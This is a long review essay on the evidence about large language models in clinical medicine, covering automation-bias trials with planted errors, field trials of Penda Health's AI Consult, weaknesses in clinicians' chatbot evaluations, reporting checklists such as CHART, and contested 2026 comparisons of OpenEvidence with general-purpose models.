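Researchers measure physicians' over-reliance on AI by giving them advice that contains deliberate errors. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

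Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If scores fell only on the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among physicians who read the bad advice.

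Both groups in this trial had AI advice, so it can't show whether bad AI advice leaves doctors worse off than having no AI. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a summary of a Stanford-Harvard report, nevertheless cites the trial as evidence that it does. Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians reliable at checking AI output, which is a problem for societies that offer training as the remedy.

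Clinicians who appear to over-rely on AI are sometimes making the same error independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a commercial assistant built on GPT-4o with 13 Spanish family physicians, who conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant displayed suggestions during about half of the consultations. The physicians' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. This comparison favors the assistant because the unassisted physicians could not look anything up. Two of the three researchers also work for or with the company that makes it.

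In the unassisted consultations, the assistant ran in the background and the physicians could not see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8 percent of the time in these consultations and 55.8 percent of the time when the suggestion was on the screen. Only the difference of 17 percentage points can be over-reliance, and with so few cases it could be due to chance.

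A warning next to the advice may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians who had trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light that averaged the ratings of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But other LLMs may spot planted errors more easily than errors ChatGPT makes on its own, because they may share the latter, and the light would then stay green.

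### A worked example of checking

A clinician who checks an LLM can reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happens. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an assistant built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, though there was no separate control group.

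Physicians switched to the correct answer 64.3 percent of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept the correct answer 64.6 percent of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong.

Suppose, then, that a doctor would get 700 of 1,000 cases right alone, accepts 65 percent of the correct advice that contradicts a wrong first answer, and rejects 65 percent of the wrong advice that contradicts a right one. Suppose also that the AI is equally accurate on the cases the doctor finds hard and the cases the doctor finds easy. The number of correct decisions after checking is then:

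cases both get right + 0.65 × cases only the AI gets right + 0.65 × cases only the doctor gets right

| AI's accuracy alone | Both right | Doctor accepts correct advice | Doctor rejects wrong advice | Correct after checking, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 280 | 78 | 273 | 631 |
| 60% | 420 | 117 | 182 | 719 |
| 80% | 560 | 156 | 91 | 807 |
| 95% | 665 | 185 | 23 | 873 |

The doctor behaves the same way in every row. The doctor would do better to ignore the worst AI. The doctor and the 60 percent AI together are more accurate than either alone. When the AI's accuracy is above about 81 percent, the doctor's checking makes the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own answers. With the 95 percent AI, the doctor catches 23 of its 50 errors but rejects 100 of its correct answers, for a net loss of 77.

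Better vigilance alone would not fix this. A doctor who never accepted a wrong answer from the AI would catch 35 of the 50 errors, since the doctor would also have been wrong on the other 15. To avoid a net loss, that doctor would still have to accept at least 88 percent of the AI's correct advice that contradicted the doctor's own wrong first answer. As models improve, doctors who check them need to get better at recognizing their own errors.

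The assumption about hard and easy cases favors the doctor, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5 percent of decisions, about 5 percentage points better than the physicians who checked it. Physicians had initially been right in only 48 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong.

The calculation also treats all errors as equal, which favors the AI. Preventing one fatal overdose is worth losing several small improvements in care. A doctor could also accept routine advice and question only what could do serious harm. This would make checking more valuable even if average accuracy did not improve.

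Showing sources affects whether physicians accept correct advice and whether they reject wrong advice. Physicians who thought at least one citation supported CORA's correct answer adopted it 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when they saw no support. But when they thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 otherwise. These numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to agree may have rated the citations generously. Still, they are a reason for caution about the FDA's exemption for advice software, which relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation.

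### What simulated cases leave out

In a written case, a clinician has already questioned and examined the patient, decided what matters and left out most of the rest. Goh and colleagues gave this as a reason not to take their result as support for letting LLMs diagnose without physicians. A model that scores 92 percent on such a summary may do worse when a patient forgets to mention a drug.

Models can also be sensitive to how a question is presented. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct choice in exam questions with "none of the other answers," and some models' accuracy fell by more than a third. When Wu and colleagues changed details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice, every model did worse. Handler also cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, only 5 percent of which used real patient data.

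In one study that used real records, OpenAI's o1 diagnosed 76 emergency cases at a Boston hospital better than doctors did, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). This partly answers the objection about tidy summaries, but the model still worked from what the hospital's staff had chosen to record.

Simulations probably also misrepresent how well clinicians check AI output in practice. A volunteer with an hour for six cases can think harder than a physician answering messages between appointments, but has less reason to be careful because no patient can be harmed. In the trials with planted errors, half the cases contained one, a far higher rate than a physician would see with a good model. Frequent errors keep people alert, so these trials may understate how easily a rare error gets through.

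Planted errors also give the physician something to question. But in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, more than 80 percent of the errors that could have caused severe harm were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. This supports SGIM's argument that physicians will struggle to notice what an answer leaves out.

### Trials in working clinics

The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not physicians. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the notes as the clinician types them and comments without being asked.

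Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from an early version of the tool, which 16 clinics used between July and September 2024. The tool's guidance fitted local guidelines in 99 percent of visits, but it made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the final notes fully removed a risk in the clinician's first version. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of visits. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

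*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, then followed 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Reviewers judged these errors from the records, so the study shows improvement only in decisions as they were recorded.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult, which ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other.

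The odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. But the result was compatible with anything from 45 percent lower odds to 8 percent higher odds, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced failures. Expert reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better.

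The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to the tool's most serious warnings, called red alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them and judged 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28 percent. In the 2024 records, clinicians had let some harmful advice into their notes. In the trial, they usually followed the advice only in part or not at all, although most of it was sound. The same network of clinics therefore had both problems that the worked example describes.

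The trial could have missed a benefit because Penda already audits its clinicians regularly, treatment failures were rare, and the researchers estimated that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* acknowledges that the result may not carry over to richer countries, where care is often better to begin with. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the clinicians' review added.

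Clinicians may also stop using a tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* found that use declined steadily over four weeks in an emergency department pilot, although the tool appeared safe.

### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

Defenders of oversight can accept all of this and still want a clinician involved, in part so that a harmed patient has someone to hold accountable. Everett and colleagues expect the division of work between clinicians and AI to depend partly on policies about human responsibility, however capable the AI becomes. A clinician could be responsible for an AI system without reading every output, by setting its limits and auditing a sample of its work, much as a hospital's medical director is responsible for many decisions that other people make. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move in this direction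 because reviewing every output will become unsustainable.

Consent is a stronger reason to keep a clinician involved, but it supports a conversation with the patient rather than a check of AI output. A patient deciding whether to have surgery needs to understand the choices and say which risks are acceptable. Two patients with the same scan may reasonably choose differently, so even a perfectly accurate diagnosis would not settle the decision. A doctor who spends the visit checking AI output has less time to have that conversation.

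The third reason is that some patients will not resemble the test cases. A model's training data may include few patients with a rare combination of diseases, or its input may not mention that the local pharmacy has run out of the standard drug. A clinician who can examine the patient and knows the clinic can catch such problems, and average scores on written cases give little information about them. But the clinician has to notice that the case is unusual, which is harder after the AI has been right hundreds of times in a row.

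Researchers could test the rule directly by randomly assigning the same low-risk task to an LLM with or without clinician review, then counting the errors that reach patients. Utah is well placed to do this in its prescribing pilot, where routine physician review already ends after an initial period.

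## What clinicians' own tests of chatbots measure

Clinicians more often publish studies in which they ask a chatbot questions and score its answers themselves than trials in which physicians work with an LLM, which take months to organize. No patient is treated on the chatbot's advice, and a few physicians can do such a study in their spare time, without funding or the vendor's permission. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, searched three databases in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and found 137 such studies. Two thirds of them tested advice about treatment.

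### Where error enters

*Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* is a typical example from emergency medicine. The researchers chose ten questions about common reasons for visiting an emergency department and judged how four chatbots answered them. They found no standard way to score the answers, so they made their own from earlier papers and the opinions of emergency medicine faculty.

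Suppose three kidney specialists test a chatbot on kidney stones. They write 20 questions, paste each one into the chatbot once, read the answers together, mark 17 correct and report that the chatbot is 85 percent accurate. Each of these steps can mislead them.

The questions come from specialists, so they are clear, complete and correctly spelled. A patient might type "why does my side hurt" without mentioning a fever, which can make a kidney stone an emergency. No more than 20 of the 137 studies used questions that patients had posted online. If specialists instead copy questions from a medical society's patient page, the model may have learned the answers from that page, and the test partly measures its recall of them. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology papers, 109 of which tested LLMs on radiology cases.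 In 71 of the 109, the researchers used public cases without rewording them.

Twenty questions are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. Even if they were a random sample of what patients ask, 17 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 64 to 95 percent. Only three of the 137 studies included a calculation of how many questions the researchers needed.

An LLM's word choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice one time in ten on a particular question, specialists who ask it once have a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, and those who ask it ten times have a 35 percent chance. Asking each question once matters less for estimating average accuracy, because new questions usually improve that estimate more than repeated ones do. But a single answer can't show whether the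 chatbot reliably sends a feverish patient to the emergency department.

The specialists rating the answers also know that a chatbot wrote them, so those who expect AI to fail may look harder for faults, and enthusiasts may forgive them. Researchers can reduce this bias by hiding the source of the answers and shuffling their order. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review by Yang, Ko and Woo, covers 71 studies in which people rated LLM answers on health. At least 22 of the studies had only one or two raters, and the limitation that researchers most often acknowledged was the raters' subjectivity. In some studies, clinicians judged whether patients would understand an answer, though patients could have judged this better.

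Finally, the three specialists decide what counts as correct while they read. If they haven't listed beforehand the points a good answer must include, they may pass a fluent answer without noticing that it omits the warning about fever. The names of the scores can also mislead. Yang and colleagues found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others.

Huo and colleagues counted how often researchers reported taking precautions at each step.

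| Step | What the researchers reported | Studies (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Drew on expert opinion | 43 (31%) |
| | Drew on clinical guidelines | 24 (18%) |
| | Gave no source for the questions | 37 (27%) |
| Asking | Gave the date | 54 (39%) |
| | Repeated questions to check consistency | 3 (2%) |
| Scoring | Hid the source of the answers from raters | 16 (12%) |
| | Randomized the order of the answers | 0 |
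| | Used guidelines to define a correct answer | 21 (15%) |
| | Relied on their own judgment, citing no source | 89 (65%) |

Some teams may have hidden the source without saying so, since the review could count only what papers stated. The review also covers only the first wave of studies, and repetition seems to have become more common since then. Yang and colleagues, whose review runs to July 2025, found that 8 of 71 studies scored consistency across repeated answers, and Suh and colleagues found that 51 of 246 radiology studies ran their queries more than once. The size of the increase is uncertain because the reviews cover different fields and define repetition differently.

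### Safety and privacy

An accuracy score counts all errors alike, so a chatbot loses as many points for wrong advice on how much water to drink as for telling a feverish patient to wait until Monday. Few researchers score harm separately, which they have to do to learn whether a chatbot is safe.

Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, sorted 247 studies by what they measured. Accuracy was measured in 143 studies, harmful information in 23, the handling of high-risk uses in 20, privacy in two and security in none. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller sample, in which 12 of 71 studies rated whether an answer could cause harm. Those 12 included 10 of the 45 studies of advice for patients and the public, but only 2 of the 26 studies of clinical uses, perhaps because researchers assumed that a clinician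 would catch the error.

The categories in the larger review are crude. Matsuoka and colleagues took them from Japanese government guidelines for business and used an LLM to help sort the studies. Words such as "concise" and "comprehensive" counted toward fairness and inclusiveness, so many of the 93 studies in that category may have nothing to do with bias. No human readers independently checked the sorting. The review also included only studies with numerical results, which excludes legal or technical analyses of how vendors handle data.

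The near absence of privacy and security from these tests is still credible, because a physician reading an answer about kidney stones can't tell whether the vendor stores the question, trains on it or protects it from hackers. Finding out requires the contract and access to the system, which a hospital's lawyers and security staff can get but specialists using a free account can't. The low number of tests that measure harm is a more serious failing, because harm is what clinicians are best placed to judge.

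### Four chatbots and 222 patient questions

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, avoided several of these faults. They call their study red-teaming, which usually means trying to make a system fail, but they asked ordinary questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" They took 91 from a Google data set of common health searches and collected another 131, mainly on children's and women's health, through a search engine. All 222 sought advice about diagnosis or treatment.

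Two members of the team entered each question, with nothing added, on the public websites of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Llama, almost all between September and December 2024. They replaced the chatbots' names with random codes and shuffled the four answers to each question. Fifteen physicians who had not collected any answers then rated them. To be acceptable, an answer had to match what a board-certified specialist would write. The physicians labeled any worse answer problematic and tagged what was wrong with it.

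The clinicians rated 21.6 percent of Claude's answers problematic, compared with 27.5 percent for Gemini, 31.5 percent for GPT-4o and 43.2 percent for Llama. They considered an answer unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient, and rated 5.0 percent of Claude's answers unsafe, 13.1 percent of Llama's and 13.5 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o suggested giving a constipated baby water, which can be fatal to young infants. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could bottle-feed her baby milk from the affected breast, which could pass on an infection that often kills infants.

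The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient. For instance, when a parent asked what to do about a swallowed penny, the physician objected that GPT-4o hadn't checked whether it might have been a button battery, which needs emergency removal. A careful doctor on the telephone would check, but one replying in writing might also have taken the parent at their word. The researchers stopped after one message, so neither the chatbot nor the parent could add anything.

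Only one physician rated the answers to each question, which casts more doubt on the percentages than on the ranking. A strict physician would have marked down all four chatbots, so the comparison between them is still fair, but a more lenient panel might have reported much lower rates in the same order. Strictness may also help explain why all four chatbots failed on the same nine questions. The physicians worked from written definitions with examples but had no answer key, so each compared the answers with their own idea of what a specialist would write.

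Some of the conclusions go further than the data. Draelos and colleagues call GPT-4o the least safe of the four chatbots, but it gave 30 unsafe answers out of 222 (13.5 percent), only one more than Llama (13.1 percent). They also calculate that a 5 percent rate would mean more than 2 million unsafe answers a month, since 43 million Americans ask chatbots medical questions at least monthly. But they chose their test questions for their high potential for harm, and the estimate applies the resulting rate to all medical questions, including harmless requests for facts. It also counts only one question per person, though many people must ask more. The true total could therefore be higher or lower.

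Draelos and colleagues did not compare the chatbots with physicians. They suggest that physicians give unsafe advice far less than 5 percent of the time because they know the patient and can consult the record. This is plausible for a patient's own doctor, but they had no data on it. They could have asked other physicians to answer some of the questions and mixed those answers in with the chatbots' answers. Without that comparison, the study shows that one chatbot did better than another but not whether a patient who can't reach a doctor should use either.

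Draelos paid for the research personally and runs a health AI consulting company. The team promised to publish all the questions, answers and ratings, which would let other physicians score the same answers and measure how often they agree.

### Checklists for reporting a test

Researchers who found these papers hard to interpret have written checklists of the details a study must report. Huo's group based one, called CHART, on its review of the 137 studies. The review yielded 120 candidate items, according to *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025). In two rounds of voting, 531 clinicians, researchers, journal editors, ethicists, patients and others rated the items, and a panel of 48 settled the final list over three meetings. Researchers who had published chatbot studies then tested the draft on published papers.

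Under CHART, authors report which model and chatbot they tested, how they developed their questions, the dates and places of the queries, and the number of chat sessions. They also report who scored the answers, what standard defined success, why they chose the sample size, and where readers can find the data. An accompanying diagram has a space for the number of repeated queries and any discrepancies between them.

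Radiologists and AI researchers produced a broader checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026). It adds questions about whether the test material might have been in the model's training data, which settings controlled randomness, and how the researchers would watch for failures in clinical use. The group did not test it with outside users before releasing it. The older TRIPOD-LLM extends a checklist for studies that predict a patient's diagnosis or prognosis.

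| Checklist | Published | Who wrote it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | July 2024 | Gallifant, Afshar and others | Modules that vary with the type of study |
| CHART | August 2025 | 48 panelists, after a survey of 531 people | 12 items with 39 subitems |
| REFINE | February 2026 | 57 contributors from 17 countries, about two thirds of them in radiology AI | 44 items in six sections |

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) is another list, for studies in which LLMs summarize medical records. A group of radiology researchers published MI-CLEAR-LLM, a short list of minimum items, in September 2024. Authors can therefore choose among overlapping lists, and an editor has to know which one fits the manuscript.

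Six journals published CHART simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogs reporting guidelines. The ICMJE's editors had also announced their trial registration requirement in all their journals at once, but they refused papers that did not comply. The REFINE group only proposes that journals add its checklist to their instructions for authors, which would change little if editors accepted papers without it.

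The best evidence on compliance comes from Suh and colleagues, who compared radiology studies published before and after TRIPOD-LLM appeared on July 25, 2024.

| Detail reported | Before (124 studies) | After (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of the prompts | 52% | 30% |
| Date the researchers used the model | 37% | 34% |
| Number of times they asked | 27% | 18% |

Only the fall in reporting of full prompts was statistically significant, and more of the later papers gave partial examples instead. The comparison provides no evidence that the checklist helped, but it came too early to show that it failed. The later period ended in December 2024, so researchers had probably submitted many of those papers before TRIPOD-LLM existed. One of the reviewers, Chong Hyun Suh, also helped write MI-CLEAR-LLM, and the team judged the papers partly against that list.

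Khoruzhaya and colleagues report that 211 of 216 studies of medical summaries cited no reporting standard. Many of those papers predate the checklists written for LLMs. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that they often left out details about data and prompts and seldom shared code.

Some authors now submit completed CHART checklists, but a study can complete the checklist and still be a weak test. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* includes a full checklist and reports its methods openly. The researchers asked five models the same 20 questions and collected one answer to each, for a total of 100 answers. CHART requires authors to report these numbers but sets no minimum.

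Authors can also leave an item effectively blank. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, from a library journal, has "N/A" where CHART calls for a study protocol. A protocol is a plan researchers write before they see any results, and any test of a chatbot could have one. An editor could return such a checklist. The ICMJE similarly ruled that meaningless entries in the trial registry would not count.

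Checklists still help readers discount weak evidence. A reader who knows that the kidney specialists asked each of their 20 questions only once and scored the answers themselves can see why their 85 percent result deserves little weight.

### What a hospital can learn

Published tests can help a hospital choosing between two chatbots that draft replies to patients' messages eliminate a poor candidate, especially if several teams using different questions found the same weakness. The tests also provide examples of dangerous mistakes, such as suggesting water for a constipated newborn, that the hospital could check for in both products.

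Published tests are much less useful for choosing between two good products. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* tested five chatbots on 61 questions about a vaginal infection and detected no overall difference in safety, but all five gave some unsafe or potentially misleading answers. The researchers warn that failing to detect a difference doesn't establish equal safety. If one product gave unsafe replies 4 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need about 6,700 answers from each product, which few clinicians have time to score.

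A vendor's product may also differ from the chatbot tested in a paper. The vendor may have added its own instructions, a library of guidelines or access to the patient's record, any of which could make the answers better or worse than those from a free website. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a 2026 test of nutrition advice, compares chatbots as the public used them rather than the underlying models. The model behind a website may also change, as *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* notes, and few clinicians' papers identify the exact version. Results for products that clinicians already use at work, such as the medical search tool OpenEvidence, are closer to what a hospital needs, but they also depend on the vendor's setup.

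A chatbot can give good answers and still be used poorly. In the first GPT-4 trial, physicians who used the model scored well below the model alone. Testing a chatbot's answers doesn't show whether a nurse will read a draft before sending it, whether the patient will understand it, or whether anyone's health will improve. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which followed CHART, cautions against reading its results as permanent rankings or as evidence about patients' outcomes.

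A hospital could learn more by running its own test. It could remove patients' identities from 300 real messages and have both products draft replies in the configuration it plans to buy. Clinicians would write down beforehand what each reply must include. The hospital would then mix the drafts with replies from its own staff, and two clinicians would each score all 900 without knowing the source. At two minutes a rating, the scoring would take 60 hours. If the hospital kept the questions private, it could repeat the test whenever a vendor changed the model, with less risk that the new model had trained on them.

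Even if the raters found no unsafe reply among one product's 300 drafts, a hospital that answers 1,000 messages a week could still get up to ten unsafe drafts a week. A clean result in Utah's review of 250 renewals would also leave room for harm.

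## Two contested tests of products in use

In 2026 *Nature Medicine* published two tests of medical chatbots, and the chatbots' makers publicly disputed the results. In February, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, often told people with emergencies that they could wait. In June, researchers at NYU Langone Health reported that two chatbots made for clinicians gave worse answers than general-purpose models. People were already using all three products, so a convincing result could have changed what the companies sold, what hospitals bought or what societies advised.

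### General models against clinical tools

OpenEvidence, which is free to verified US clinicians and earns money from advertising, searches the medical literature and has an LLM write an answer from what it finds. UpToDate Expert AI does the same with UpToDate, a reference work that hospitals and physicians subscribe to. In *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues compared the two with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on three sets of questions:

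- 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam, from a public collection called MedQA.
- 500 messages from HealthBench, a public collection of health conversations that OpenAI developed. Three LLMs graded the answers by majority vote.
- 100 questions that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which product had written them. Three physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

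The physicians' ratings come from the *Peer Review File*, in which the journal published the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies. The other scores come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

| Product | Exam questions | HealthBench | Physicians' rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
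| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google's AI search summaries | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but the gap was less than half a point. The physicians found no significant difference in how often the products gave harmful advice or invented facts. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84. If the overall rating is a plain average of the four scores, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.4 on the other three, not far below the general models. UpToDate refused 19 percent of the questions, which annoys a busy physician but may be safer than guessing.

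The physicians agreed poorly about individual answers. Their agreement was 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, probably in part because most answers earned a 3 or a 4. An average of 300 ratings per product is steadier than any single rating, so the ranking is credible for these 100 questions.

### What peer review changed

The version that the NYU team submitted in December 2025 used only the two public collections and had no physician ratings. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers, and GPT-5 ranked first. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, supplied the grader and made one of the leading models. The reviewer also suspected that the general models had been trained on both collections, and complained that the team had not checked for harmful advice.

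The editors asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians, so the authors built the set of 100 real questions. They also replaced the single grader with three models from different companies, removed adoption figures that came from company publicity, and stopped comparing the two clinical tools as a group with the three general models. In the second round, the reviewer noted that the new graders were among the models under test and added, "We are being played by the tech companies." The authors then agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

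One weakness remained after the review. For the revision, the authors updated the general models and queried them in February 2026, but they appear to have kept the clinical tools' older answers to the public questions, which dated from September 2025 for OpenEvidence and November for UpToDate. The HealthBench gap may therefore be partly due to comparing newer models with older products. When the reviewer asked about versions, the authors gave the dates, so readers can allow for this. They queried the clinical tools again in February for the 100 real questions, so the problem doesn't affect the main evidence.

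### Which complaints hold

According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, OpenEvidence alleged that the paper had irredeemable flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest, and wrote to the journal's editors demanding a retraction and a public apology.

The company's main scientific complaint was contamination, meaning that a model was trained on the test questions. The objection is fair for the two public collections, and the authors concede that they can't rule it out. But it can't explain the result on the NYU questions, which had never been public. The company had also relied on such tests itself, advertising a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025, as Kucharski recalls in *Benchmark bickering*.

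The complaint about HealthBench's scoring is also fair. OpenEvidence gave an example of its answer losing 20 percent for lacking a particular email header. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, argued that LLM graders reward answers that resemble their own. These points weaken a part of the study that the researchers had already given less weight.

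OpenEvidence also objected that the real questions were added only after reviewers criticized the first version. That is true, but peer review is supposed to lead to such revisions.

UpToDate's objection that nobody can reproduce the sample is stronger. The researchers released their scoring guide and some examples but not all 100 questions. They had a good reason to withhold the rest, since future models could train on published questions. But without the full set, outsiders can't judge whether the questions were typical or ask other physicians to rate the same answers.

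Prasad (2026), in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, dismissed the ranking as already obsolete when it was published, at least four months after the tests. The objections to the method would also apply to a newer ranking.

### The study that OpenEvidence helped run

Palmer reports that three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers for a new comparison. Within two weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) posted the result as a preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Physicians in the matching specialty saw two answers side by side, without the tools' names, and said which was better on five measures.

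The main result was a win margin, the percentage of comparisons a product won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's margin was +25 points, Claude's and Gemini's were near zero, and GPT-5.5's was −21. Many comparisons were ties. In comparisons between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5's 15 percent.

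In both studies, the real questions came from users of the kind of product that won. NYU clinicians had asked a version of GPT theirs, and Oermann told Palmer that those questions were short and those in the rival study far longer. Physicians presumably learn what each tool is good at and ask it questions that suit it. Adam Rodman, a physician who was not involved in either study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

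The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, though. Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and physicians again preferred OpenEvidence, by 14 points on accuracy. The NYU team had put OpenEvidence 25 points behind GPT-5.2 on its own HealthBench sample. The samples and model versions differed, and OpenEvidence may have improved since September 2025. But physicians choosing between two answers also seem to reward different qualities than LLMs do when they mark answers against a list.

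The preprint also has weaknesses. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians to recruit raters, and only 149, or 1.2 percent, completed the survey. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 23 points compared with 34 among account holders, so loyalty explains only part of the result. Half the comparisons took about two minutes or less, which is little time to check two medical answers.

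OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources, but the physicians saw no citations and judged from the text alone. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) give this result some support in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*. They examined 4,979 citations from the product and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not test whether the cited papers supported its claims.

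A third comparison depends less on any one vendor. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues added clinical chatbots to their NOHARM benchmark. According to Palmer, four of these chatbots, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 percent for the general models.

This is the best evidence that clinical tools have a safety advantage. It conflicts with the NYU raters' notes on low-scoring answers, which mentioned missing safety information 12 times for OpenEvidence and two to four times for each general model. But the notes were optional, and the researchers sorted them into categories afterward, so they deserve less weight.

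### Sales and features after the study

Neither company has publicly said that it changed its product because of the NYU study. In July, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which gives an answer a letter grade for the strength of the research behind it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* presents the feature as a response to clinicians' need to know how much to trust an answer, and does not mention the study. A letter grade also doesn't address unclear writing, the fault that the NYU physicians noticed most.

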